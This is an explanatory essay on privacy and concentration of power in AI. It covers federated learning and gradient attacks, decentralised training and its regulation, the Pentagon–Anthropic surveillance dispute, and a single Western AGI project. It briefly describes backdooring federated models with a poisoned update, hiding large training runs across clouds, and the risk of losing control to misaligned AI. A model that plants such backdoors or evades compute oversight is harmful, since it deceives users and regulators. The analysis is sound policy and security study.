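If each user's risk is independent, local storage doubles the average loss but makes the loss in the worst year about 50 times smaller than the provider's. Many people would accept that trade-off, particularly if they fear a government or a blackmailer getting everyone's secrets at once. But OpenClaw users all run much the same software, and the January flaw affected every version before the fix. When a shared flaw is possible, the worst-year loss is no longer small, though it is still less than a third of the provider's.

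A local agent with a remote model does badly on both measures, because data can leak from the user's machine or from the model provider. The provider can reduce its share of the risk by not keeping any data. If it does keep data, the argument that many small breaches are better than one large one applies only to people who also run the model locally, and most OpenClaw users probably don't.

The number of people affected by a breach also doesn't measure how much each person loses. A provider's store may contain months of chats, but an agent's computer may also hold the passwords to its owner's email and work accounts. OpenClaw spreads data among many owners but keeps much of each owner's data and account access in one place, a convenience that SecurityScorecard describes as "a concentration of risk". In February, according to Claw Times, a seller on a criminal forum offered access to a chief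 executive's AI assistant, and that one breach could have harmed an entire company.

Owners can reduce the harm from each break-in. NVIDIA strongly recommends running OpenClaw on a separate machine and copying over only the data it needs. Someone who mainly wants to ask private questions can go further and use a local model with no tools, which even a modest graphics card can run.

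## Training spread over many machines

Someone who runs a local model keeps their prompts on their own machine, but the model still came from a developer with a large data centre. Two often-confused practices spread the training itself over many machines. Federated learning aims to protect privacy by keeping data on users' devices and sending only changes to the model to a central server. Decentralised training gathers enough computing power to train one model by connecting computers in many places, sometimes with many owners, over ordinary networks, and the training data is usually public text.

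### How Gboard learns from people's typing

Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, suggests the next word as someone types. It learns best from what people actually write, including love letters and medical news. Google uses federated learning to train on this text without collecting it.

In each round, a server sends the current model to a few hundred phones that are idle, charging and on Wi-Fi. Each phone trains its copy briefly on its own text and sends back the change in the weights. If phone *k* trained on *n*<sub>*k*</sub> of the round's *n* examples, and its weights changed by Δ<sub>*k*</sub>, the server computes

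*w*<sub>new</sub> = *w*<sub>old</sub> + Σ (*n*<sub>*k*</sub>/*n*) Δ<sub>*k*</sub>.

Suppose one phone with 30 sentences raises a weight by 0.4 and another with 10 sentences lowers it by 0.2. The server raises the weight by 0.75 × 0.4 − 0.25 × 0.2, or 0.25.

Hard, Rao and colleagues (2018) reported the early results in *Federated Learning for Mobile Keyboard Prediction*. Their model had only 1.4 million weights and learned from 600 million sentences on 1.5 million phones in four or five days. In a live test, its top suggestion matched the user's next word about 5.8% of the times that suggestions appeared, compared with 5.2% for Google's older Gboard method. A model of the same design, trained on a server with text that users had agreed to share, also scored about 5.8%, so leaving the text on the phones did not reduce accuracy.

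### Recovering text from an update

Keeping text on the phone does not keep it secret, because the update depends on the text. The simplest case is a linear layer, a common part of language models, which multiplies its input *x* by weights *W* and adds a bias *b*:

*y* = *Wx* + *b*.

Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how the model's loss changes as that weight changes. By the chain rule, the gradient for the bias equals the gradient for the output, and the gradient for a weight equals that same gradient times the input the weight multiplies. Anyone who has both can divide the weight's gradient by the bias's to get the input.

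For example, if the input is (3, 5), the weights are (0.2, 0.1) and the bias is 0.4, the output is 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.5. If the right answer is 1 and the loss is half the squared difference, the error is 0.5. The weight gradients are 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, and the bias gradient is 0.5. Dividing each weight gradient by the bias gradient gives 1.5/0.5 = 3 and 2.5/0.5 = 5, which is the private input. The phone may scale its update by a learning rate before sending it, but the scaling cancels in the division.

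Training on several examples at once gives some protection. If a second input of (1, 2) produces an error of 0.25, the summed gradients are 1.75 and 3 for the weights and 0.75 for the bias. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient then gives (2.33, 4), a blend of the two inputs. But a layer with many outputs gives an attacker many blends in different proportions, which may be enough to separate the inputs.

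Researchers have recovered training data from the gradients of real models. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), Zhu, Liu and Han recovered both images and text by adjusting dummy data until it produced the same gradients as the original data. In *DAGER* (2024), Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues recovered batches of up to 128 pieces of text from language models almost perfectly. The attack is harder when a phone trains for several steps before reporting back, but this doesn't guarantee privacy.

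### Hiding each update

Secure aggregation lets the server compute the sum of many updates without seeing any one of them. Suppose Ana's phone has an update of 5 and Ben's has 2. The phones share a secret random number, say 9. Ana's phone adds it and sends 14, while Ben's subtracts it and sends −7. Neither message reveals the original update, but the two messages add up to 7, the sum of the updates. With more phones, each pair shares a random number, and the full protocol still works if some phones drop out partway.

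The method barely reduces accuracy, since the random numbers cancel, but it requires sending more data. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017) calculated in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* that 1,024 phones sending about a million numbers each would transmit 1.73 times as much data as they would without the method.

A dishonest server can still isolate one user's update. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (2022), by Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, describes an attack in which the server sends every user except the target a rigged model that produces updates of zero, so the sum contains only the target's update. Even when the server is honest, the sum can reveal a rare phrase if only one person in the group typed it.

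*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes more than 20 Gboard models, only two of which used secure aggregation. For the others, users had to trust Google to combine the updates without examining them.

### Limiting what the model can reveal

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about one person from the result of a computation. Each phone first shrinks any update above a fixed size *C*, so nobody can have too much influence. The server then adds random noise to the sum. Formally, a training method *M* is differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ only in one person's data, and any set *S* of possible results,

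P(*M*(*D*) in *S*) ≤ *e*<sup>*ε*</sup> × P(*M*(*D*′) in *S*) + *δ*.

Here *e* is about 2.718, and *δ* is a tiny allowance for failure. A small *ε* means the finished model would look much the same whether or not the person took part. If *ε* is 1, an observer who thinks there is an even chance that someone's messages were in the training data can become at most about 73% sure by studying the model.

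By February 2024, Google had launched more than 30 Gboard models with such guarantees in over 15 countries. It set *δ* at one in ten billion, and *ε* ranged from 0.994 to 13.69. The lowest *ε* limits the change in probability to a factor of 2.7, while the highest allows a factor of about 880,000. Both figures are worst-case limits, and real leakage is probably much smaller, but an *ε* of 13.69 guarantees users very little.

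The noise harms accuracy less when more people take part. Noise with a typical size of *σC* in the sum has a size of *σC*/*n* in the average over *n* phones, so going from 100 phones to 10,000 makes the noise in the average 100 times smaller. This suits a keyboard with many users, but a hospital with 200 patients who have a rare disease would have to accept a weak privacy guarantee or a poor model.

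Differential privacy also makes larger models much less capable. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a model with a billion weights that it trained with differential privacy from the start, in its own data centres. VaultGemma scored about 11% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, while Google's ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size scored about 40%. Google judged VaultGemma roughly as useful as non-private models from five years earlier. But testers who gave it 50-token openings from its training data found no sign that it had memorised what came next.

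VaultGemma's guarantee has an *ε* of 2, but it covers only a single passage of 1,024 tokens. Someone whose address appears in hundreds of passages gets much weaker protection. Gboard's guarantees cover everything one device contributes, which is closer to what most people would mean by privacy.

Phones also could not train a frontier model by federated averaging, because each participant has to hold and train the full model (Toth and Oprisa, 2026, *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*). Even the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash has over 200,000 times as many weights as the early Gboard model. Toth and Oprisa propose training separate blocks of a model on separate machines, each block with its own training goal. Their method came close to the quality of ordinary training, but only in small experiments.

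### When private updates hide sabotage

A participant can also send a harmful update on purpose. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues showed that an attacker chosen for a single round could plant a hidden behaviour in the shared model, such as finishing a particular sentence with words of the attacker's choice. Secure aggregation protects participants' privacy by hiding their individual updates from the server, but this also prevents the server from checking those updates for attacks, which makes the model less safe for everyone who uses it.

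Limiting the size of each update restricts how much one person's update can reveal and how much damage it can do. A large group of attackers, or one attacker with thousands of fake phones, can still do damage by sending many small updates that push the model in the same direction.

### Training across the internet

Decentralised training uses nearly the same averaging, but does so to cope with slow internet connections. In an ordinary data centre, chips exchange updates several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Home internet connections are far too slow for this. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training the 671-billion-weight model DeepSeek V3 at a typical home upload speed would take 5,000 years, almost all of it spent sending updates.

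DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, lets each site train alone for *H* steps before it compares notes with the others. Let *θ*<sub>old</sub> be the weights that all *M* sites started from and *θ*<sub>*m*</sub> the weights that site *m* has reached. The average change is

Δ = (1/*M*) Σ (*θ*<sub>old</sub> − *θ*<sub>*m*</sub>).

Subtracting Δ from *θ*<sub>old</sub> would average the sites' weights. DiLoCo gets much better results by adding momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds.

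With *H* at 500, DiLoCo needs 500 times less communication and loses only a little quality. Epoch AI calculates that this cuts the 5,000 years to ten. Sending each number in 4 bits instead of 32 reduces the ten years to about 15 months. Developers can also send only the largest changes and save the rest for later.

Splitting training across more sites lowers the quality of the model. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight lowers it as much as losing a third of the computing power would. If that pattern continued, training across 10,000 sites would take about six times as much computation as training in a single data centre to produce an equally good model.

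Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a method in which sites no longer wait for each other, so one slow or broken site doesn't hold up the rest. A central program merges whatever updates have arrived, and a site that fails can catch up later. The method matched ordinary training for models of up to 9 billion weights. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent breakdowns, it kept 88% of the machines' time productive, compared with 58% for the conventional approach. Google DeepMind (2026) also used it to train a 12-billion-weight model across four US regions, over links about as fast as existing internet connections between data centres.

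### The largest runs so far

The table compares four projects that pooled computers over the internet. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of text, so the total computation is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of tokens.

| Model | Weights | Tokens | Who took part | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Approved contributors, with up to 112 H100 chips | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
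| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved contributors | 2.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | At least 70 participants, up to 20 at a time | 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards | 2.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> |

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) call the training run in *Covenant-72B* the largest of its kind at the time. Participants alternated between training for 20 minutes and exchanging updates for about 70 seconds, so the chips were busy nearly 95% of the time. Each participant sent only 64 of every 4,096 changes, using 2 bits for each.

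Anyone could join without approval, but the organisers expected at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, far beyond a hobbyist's budget. Pluralis-8B was much smaller but closer to the ideal of a volunteer project. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that its training run kept going for 40 days while machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The run achieved 63% of the efficiency of a conventional cluster of H100 chips.

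Even Covenant-72B is tiny compared with a frontier model. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest pooled runs had used about 1,000 times less computing power than the largest models at the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. Twenty participants with eight chips each have 160 chips in total, while the largest data centres then held the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, an older and weaker chip. The leading companies have kept building, and *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta cluster on the scale of a gigawatt, roughly the electricity use of 800,000 homes.

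Covenant-72B performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for the Llama model, but did worse on some tests of common sense. That is a real achievement, because Llama 2 trained on nearly twice as much text in a conventional data centre. But since Covenant-72B only matches a 2023 model, someone who wants a dangerous model would do far better to download GLM-5.3 than to organise volunteers to train one.

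### One company with many sites, or many owners

Large companies also train across several sites, but they do so because a single site may not be able to get enough electricity. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, cite GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as models trained in more than one data centre. They call this "distributed" training and reserve "decentralised" for pooled machines with no central coordinator.

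A company that trains across twelve sites still has one management, one set of safety policies and one place to serve a court order. Spreading out the machines may even increase concentration, because it lets the richest companies grow past the limits of the local power grid. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a single 10-gigawatt training run could use a dozen sites over thousands of kilometres, though it predicts that companies will build bigger single sites first.

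Pooled training spreads ownership of the machines but does not always spread control. The organisers of Covenant-72B chose the data and the design. A program called a validator tested whether each contribution improved the model on a sample of text and selected which ones to use. In Agora, a single gatekeeper program controls which machines may join. Kryś and colleagues wrote in mid-2025 that no project had yet become fully decentralised, although some aimed to.

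Unusually, each contributor to Agora holds only one slice of the model, so no contributor can take all the weights. Avraham and colleagues want the contributors to own the model collectively and earn money from it. If this works, people could use the model only through the network, so it would be neither closed nor open-weight. If the contributors agreed on safeguards, the network could enforce them, and users could not remove them as they could from a downloaded model. However, services run by Pluralis, the organiser, save copies of the model's state during training, so the weights seem better protected against contributors than against Pluralis.

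### Finding a run and stopping it

Governments can regulate frontier training fairly easily as long as it has to happen in a few enormous buildings, because they can find the buildings, ask the owners what they are training and order them to stop. Some rules also set a threshold for the computing power used in training. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train is presumed to pose a systemic risk, which brings extra duties.

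Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the European threshold, but a popular volunteer project could cross it without anyone building a data centre. Reaching it would take about 390 times the computation of Pluralis-8B, or very roughly 130,000 similar machines running for 40 days. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had 280,000 graphics processors at its peak. Kryś and colleagues caution that training is a different kind of work from simulating proteins, and adding machines would also reduce quality somewhat.

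A developer could also hide a large run by splitting it among several cloud companies, so that it looks like a modest customer to each. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring. It used to be impractical because the parts had to communicate constantly. But INTELLECT-1's machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes, and a developer trying to avoid notice could synchronise even less often.

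Cloud companies could look for signs of a training run in the traffic between their customers' machines, but they would have to share information with each other to see the whole run. They would also need to verify who their customers are and monitor what they compute. Enforcement would mean watching many ordinary businesses, most of which are doing nothing wrong, rather than inspecting a few buildings. Decentralised training therefore worsens the conflict between safety and privacy, even though the training data is mostly public.

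Stopping a run may also become harder, because the resilience that protects it from broken machines also protects it from police seizures. In smaller tests, Avraham and colleagues found that training deteriorated when fewer than about 85% of machines took part in the averaging, but recovered once the system dropped the failing ones. If police seized a third of the machines, they might only slow the run.

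Today's projects still have central points where they could be stopped. A court could order Pluralis to switch off its gatekeeper, and the participants in Covenant-72B exchanged their updates through storage run by Cloudflare, which could have closed the accounts. If a network had no such centre, a court would have nobody in particular to order to stop it. Kryś and colleagues note that people who work on decentralised AI recognise this "no off-switch" problem but have no clear solution.

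### Why regulators still have time

The computing power used in pooled training runs grew about 20-fold a year from 2020 to 2025, while that used in frontier training grew about fivefold a year. If both trends held, the gap would shrink fourfold each year, and a 1,000-fold gap would close in ln(1,000)/ln(4), or about five years. Epoch AI estimates five and a half years but doubts that pooled projects can attract enough machines to catch up this decade. The two runs of 2026 support that doubt. Covenant-72B used less than twice as much computation as Consilience, and Pluralis-8B used less than either.

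Chip controls also still apply, because low-communication methods change where the chips can be but not how many a run needs. Covenant-72B depended on advanced Nvidia chips whose export the United States restricts. Kryś and colleagues expect big companies to keep their lead, because those companies can adopt any improvement that volunteers invent.

Even with that lead, pooled training could affect safety, because a model well behind the frontier can still be dangerous. Pooled training would matter most if the developers of today's strongest open models stopped publishing weights, by choice or on government orders. At present, that would largely end the supply of new, powerful open models, but if volunteers could train their own, it would only delay them.

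### What else the methods make possible

Training that leaves data in place can help people who have good reasons not to share it. Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022), in *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, trained a model on scans of 6,314 patients with glioblastoma, a brain cancer, at 71 sites on six continents, and each site kept its own scans. The model was 33% better than one trained on public data at outlining the part of the tumour that surgeons would target. No single hospital sees enough of these patients to train such a model alone, and moving the scans abroad could have broken privacy laws.

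The hospitals' updates can still leak information, so such a project needs the same protections as Gboard. Unlike the participants in an open network, the hospitals know each other and can sign contracts. A hospital that tampered with the model or tried to reconstruct another's scans would risk its reputation.

Kryś and colleagues also see a political benefit in cheap models owned jointly by many people, which could protect individuals and smaller countries from depending on a few companies. Pluralis-8B is modest evidence that people with ordinary graphics cards can help build one. To reduce dependence on the large companies, though, such a model must be good enough that people choose it. Contributors also need a say in what it learns and who may use it, which they don't get just by donating a graphics card to somebody else's project.

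## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over surveillance

Whoever controls a model can set terms for its use, but a powerful customer may not accept them. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for every lawful purpose. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the government responded by trying to shut the company out of federal and military work. The dispute is a good test of whether a few AI providers can restrain state surveillance or are more likely to supply it.

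### From contract to blacklist

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute and relies mostly on undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for this work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

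That autumn, while discussing a new deployment of Claude, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Dario Amodei three days to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He called the threats contradictory because one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential.

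Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about surveillance until the end of their negotiations. The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown* cites anonymous sources who said the Pentagon wanted to analyse bulk data on Americans, including their locations, browsing histories and card transactions. The New York Times reported that Anthropic would have let the National Security Agency use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act if the Pentagon made a binding promise not to use Claude on unclassified commercial data.

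On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to stop all business with the company. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within a day. It accepted use of its technology for all lawful purposes but says the deal excludes mass surveillance and direct control of autonomous weapons. SecurityWeek quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the talks, as saying that Google and xAI also accepted the Pentagon's terms.

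The break was less complete than the announcements suggested. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on contract language. Later that month, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the military was using Claude extensively in the war with Iran.

### The government's case

The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and the law should decide what the military does, and that a company should not have a veto. Its spokesman said that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the Pentagon had no interest in using AI for it, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Anthropic kept offering exceptions for particular uses, but Michael told Pirate Wires that he could not foresee every exception a department of three million people would need.

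Michael also worried about depending on one supplier. Until recently, Claude had been the only AI model authorised in classified settings, and he told Fortune (2026) he feared that a guardrail might make it refuse during a battle and put troops at risk. His concern grew when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which media reports identified as the January raid that captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. The Republic notes that the company disputes parts of Michael's account of the talks.

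The government can make its case without showing that Anthropic could switch Claude off remotely, because the company trains each new version, the military will want new versions, and nobody can fully predict how a model will behave. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that operations become uncertain when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses.

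These are good reasons to choose another supplier, which Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) calls a "fundamental prerogative" of the Pentagon. They are weaker reasons for telling every military contractor to drop the company, even for work unrelated to the military. The evidence of sabotage was also thin. The California court found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a deployed model, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new version before using it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque.

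### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled on 27 August that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She set aside one designation and blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

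On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the law in this case is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views on AI, whereas Lin had found that public criticism was the main reason. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

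On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In late November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court probably would. The court had not decided by the start of December, so the second designation still kept Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain, while Lin's ruling left other agencies free to use it.

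Both courts ruled on how the government treated Anthropic. Neither had to decide whether the Pentagon may use AI to analyse Americans' commercial data, and the people in the data were not parties to either case.

### What it costs to read everyone's records

In *Carpenter* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week of someone's location records from a phone company. But Amodei points out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them into a picture of a person's life for millions of people.

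This helps explain how the Pentagon could deny any interest in mass surveillance while refusing Anthropic's terms. If "mass surveillance" means only illegal surveillance, analysing lawfully purchased data doesn't count. Michael complained that Anthropic "didn't want us to bulk-collect public information on people" with its AI. OpenAI's exclusion of mass surveillance wouldn't cover such analysis either, unless its contract defines the term more broadly than the law does.

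What protected most people was the labour of reading their records. Suppose an agency has a year of purchases, locations, web visits and public posts for each of *N* people. A model reads *I* tokens per person and writes *O* tokens of notes, at prices *p* and *q* per token. The total cost is

*N*(*Ip* + *Oq*).

An AI might read a million tokens of records per person, roughly 180 short entries a day, and write 10,000 tokens of monthly notes and a final summary. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it charged $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, so the work would cost about $5.25 per person. DeepSeek charged about $0.28 and $0.42 for its open-weight V3.2, which comes to about $0.28 per person. Prices for the same ability have been falling, so these figures probably overstate the cost in December 2026. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about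 50 hours to read the same records, which would cost $2,000 at $40 an hour.

| Reader | One person | A million people | 340 million people, about the US population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human analysts | $2,000 | $2 billion | $680 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $5.25 | $5.25 million | $1.8 billion |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | $0.28 | $284,000 | $97 million |

Reading a year of records for the whole country with the cheaper model would cost less than half the maximum value of Anthropic's Pentagon contract. An agency could also use the cheaper model on everyone and Opus only on records that looked interesting. Rereading 1% of a million people's records with Opus would add $52,500.

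The comparison somewhat exaggerates the change, because older software could already search databases and map people's contacts. Language models add the ability to understand messages and connect vague clues. The figures also leave out the cost of buying the data and matching it to the right people. Mistakes could do harm, mainly to the people described. If 1% of the summaries contained a serious error, an agency reading everyone's records would hold false information about 3.4 million people.

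Using AI to read people's records also removes a protection, because far fewer people are in a position to object. Human analysts would need 50 million hours to read a million people's records, or a year of full-time work for 25,000 analysts, some of whom might refuse or tell a journalist. A small team of engineers could run a model to do the same work.

### Four ways to get the model

A government might face a single provider that refuses, a single provider that complies, or several that compete for its contract. It might also run an open-weight model itself.

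| Arrangement | Company terms | Staff who could object | Courts | Legislation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One provider, which refuses | Forbid the use, though the provider may not see a breach | The provider's and the agency's | Can review the surveillance and any penalty on the provider | Can restrict the agency or compel the provider |
| One provider, which complies | Allow whatever the law allows | The provider's and the agency's | Can review the surveillance if someone can sue | Can restrict the agency |
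| Several competing providers | Those of the most willing provider | The chosen provider's and the agency's | Can review the surveillance if someone can sue | Can restrict the agency, whichever provider it picks |
| State runs an open-weight model | A licence at most, which the developer cannot monitor | The agency's and its contractors' | Can review the surveillance if someone can sue | Can restrict the agency |

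A sole provider has the power to refuse, as Anthropic did while Claude was the only model cleared for classified work. But Anthropic's ban on surveillance existed only in its contract. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or enforce the ban technically, so it depended on the Pentagon to keep its word. The Pentagon had good reason to keep secret work from a supplier, but that secrecy would also have hidden a breach from Anthropic, the only company that had forbidden surveillance. Training Claude to refuse would be a stronger barrier, but it could also block legitimate work. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

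Concentration makes surveillance easier if the only provider complies, because the state can get the best model from one company. That company may also hold useful data. According to The Decoder, The Atlantic reported that the Pentagon might cross-reference chatbot queries with other records. The provider's staff could still protest. The D.C. Circuit's opinion records that employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but their employers accepted the Pentagon's terms.

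Competition weakens a refusal further, because the state needs only one willing provider. If four providers each had an independent 80% chance of refusing, the chance that all four would refuse would be 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or about 41%. In practice their decisions are not independent, because punishing one company gives the others a reason to comply, while a shared standard could help them all hold out. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from", and OpenAI's quick deal supported his claim. Having more suppliers also served a legitimate aim, which was to make the military less dependent on one company.

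A government can run an open-weight model without a provider's consent. Open models have matched even the most capable closed models within months, and summarising records takes much less skill than breaking into a hardened network. An American agency might distrust a Chinese model, but American companies publish weights too. Anthropic's refusal can keep its own model out of a surveillance programme, but it can stop the programme only while the state has no adequate substitute, and the state probably already has one for reading bulk records.

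Anthropic's refusal drew public attention to what the Pentagon wanted to do with commercial data. Amodei said the law had not caught up with AI, and the Pentagon said the law should set the limits. Both are arguments for legislation, which would bind an agency whichever model it used. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have required agencies to get a court order before buying many kinds of personal data, but the Senate did not pass it.

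Courts can enforce such limits only if a case reaches them. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the people suing could not show that the government would intercept their communications. People whose records an AI model summarises in secret would have the same difficulty. A law could therefore require agencies to log what they ask AI systems to do and let independent inspectors with security clearance read the logs. The inspectors could catch breaches that Anthropic could not see.

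### States that build their own models

These remedies assume that courts and legislators can restrain the government. In an authoritarian state they often can't, and the state may not need a foreign company's AI. Amodei says Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by ending access to Claude for firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. But China has strong developers of its own, and a government with enough power over such companies can use their models whether or not they publish the weights. Even if every American company kept its models closed and refused all surveillance work, China could still use AI to watch its citizens.

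Unless they are extremely tight, chip controls are unlikely to stop a large state from running an adequate AI model on its citizens' records, though they may slow the training of better models. DeepSeek V3.2 uses about 37 billion of its weights for each token, at roughly two operations per weight, so processing a million tokens for each of 1.4 billion people would take about 10<sup>26</sup> operations. An H100 chip doing 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second would need about 8,000 years, so 8,000 of them could finish in one year. Long documents would require somewhat more computing, but a country with about a tenth of the world's AI computing capacity has far more chips than that.

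A dissident in such a country could still benefit from a model on her own laptop, because no company would receive her questions or be able to hand them to the police. The common claim that distribution helps privacy is right in that respect. But distribution by itself does not protect people from the state's own use of AI. The police could still run a model on her bank records, her travel history and her friends' messages about her.

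## One leading AI project or several

Because Anthropic and OpenAI were separate companies, Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms and the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI instead. Merging the leading Western AI efforts into a single project would remove both possibilities. The project would try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. Some supporters want to stop companies from cutting corners on safety to beat each other, while others mainly want to beat China. In 2024 a US congressional commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI, according to Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025).

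Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single merged project with several on racing, the security of the weights and the concentration of power.

### Racing, theft and power

Companies competing to build AGI have a reason to skimp on safety, and a single project would have no Western rival. Forethought expects the safety benefit of a single project to be smaller than it looks. Teams inside one project can still race each other, and regulation could slow several companies down without merging them. Competition can also improve safety, because rivals look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to appear responsible.

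Merging the leading AI projects could help or hurt the West in its race with China. Pooling the West's chips might give it a bigger lead, which would make it easier to pause at the most dangerous stage. But China might merge its own projects in response, or try to slow the American one, for instance by blockading Taiwan. A government that had justified the merger as the way to beat China would also find it politically hard to pause. The lead now seems short, with the best Chinese open models four to seven months behind in hacking, so a year-long pause could erase it.

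Merging the leading AI projects would leave thieves fewer systems to attack. Suppose five projects each have an independent 5% chance of having their model weights stolen. The chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or about 23%, so a merged project would be safer unless its own chance were higher than that. Its chance could be well above 5%, because spies would try harder to rob the only project of its kind, and a very large staff would give them more ways in. Forethought thinks merging would probably do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the skill and a strong motive. Even without a merger, the government could protect several companies or require them to protect themselves.

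Forethought worries most that a single project would concentrate power. It would have more resources than any one of several competitors, no commercial need to sell its best systems, and a closer working relationship with the government. The law could require it to let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, or forbid it from lobbying. But the project could abandon such rules much more easily than a company with rivals could ignore its customers, who would switch to a competitor.

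Forethought argues that rising training costs lead to fewer projects but not necessarily to one, although some people think they make a merger inevitable. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to build, two projects could split the revenue and both cover their costs. The government can also take control without a merger. In June 2026, a single licensing order led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide.

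### How likely is loss of control?

Forethought's best guess is that merging the leading AI projects into one would be bad overall, because it would concentrate so much power. It is not very confident in this view, but is more confident that the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

The guess depends heavily on how likely people are to lose control of AI. Forethought puts the chance of disaster from misaligned AI below 10%, which it says is lower than many others' estimates. It has not modelled how that risk compares with the risk from concentrated power. Critics object that which people hold power matters only if people, rather than the AI, end up holding it.

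An example with invented numbers shows why the objection is serious. Suppose merging would cut the chance of losing control by a quarter but raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship by five percentage points, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. If the chance of losing control starts at 8%, merging lowers it by only two points, which is less than the five it adds to the chance of dictatorship. If it starts at 40%, merging lowers it by ten points and is the better choice.

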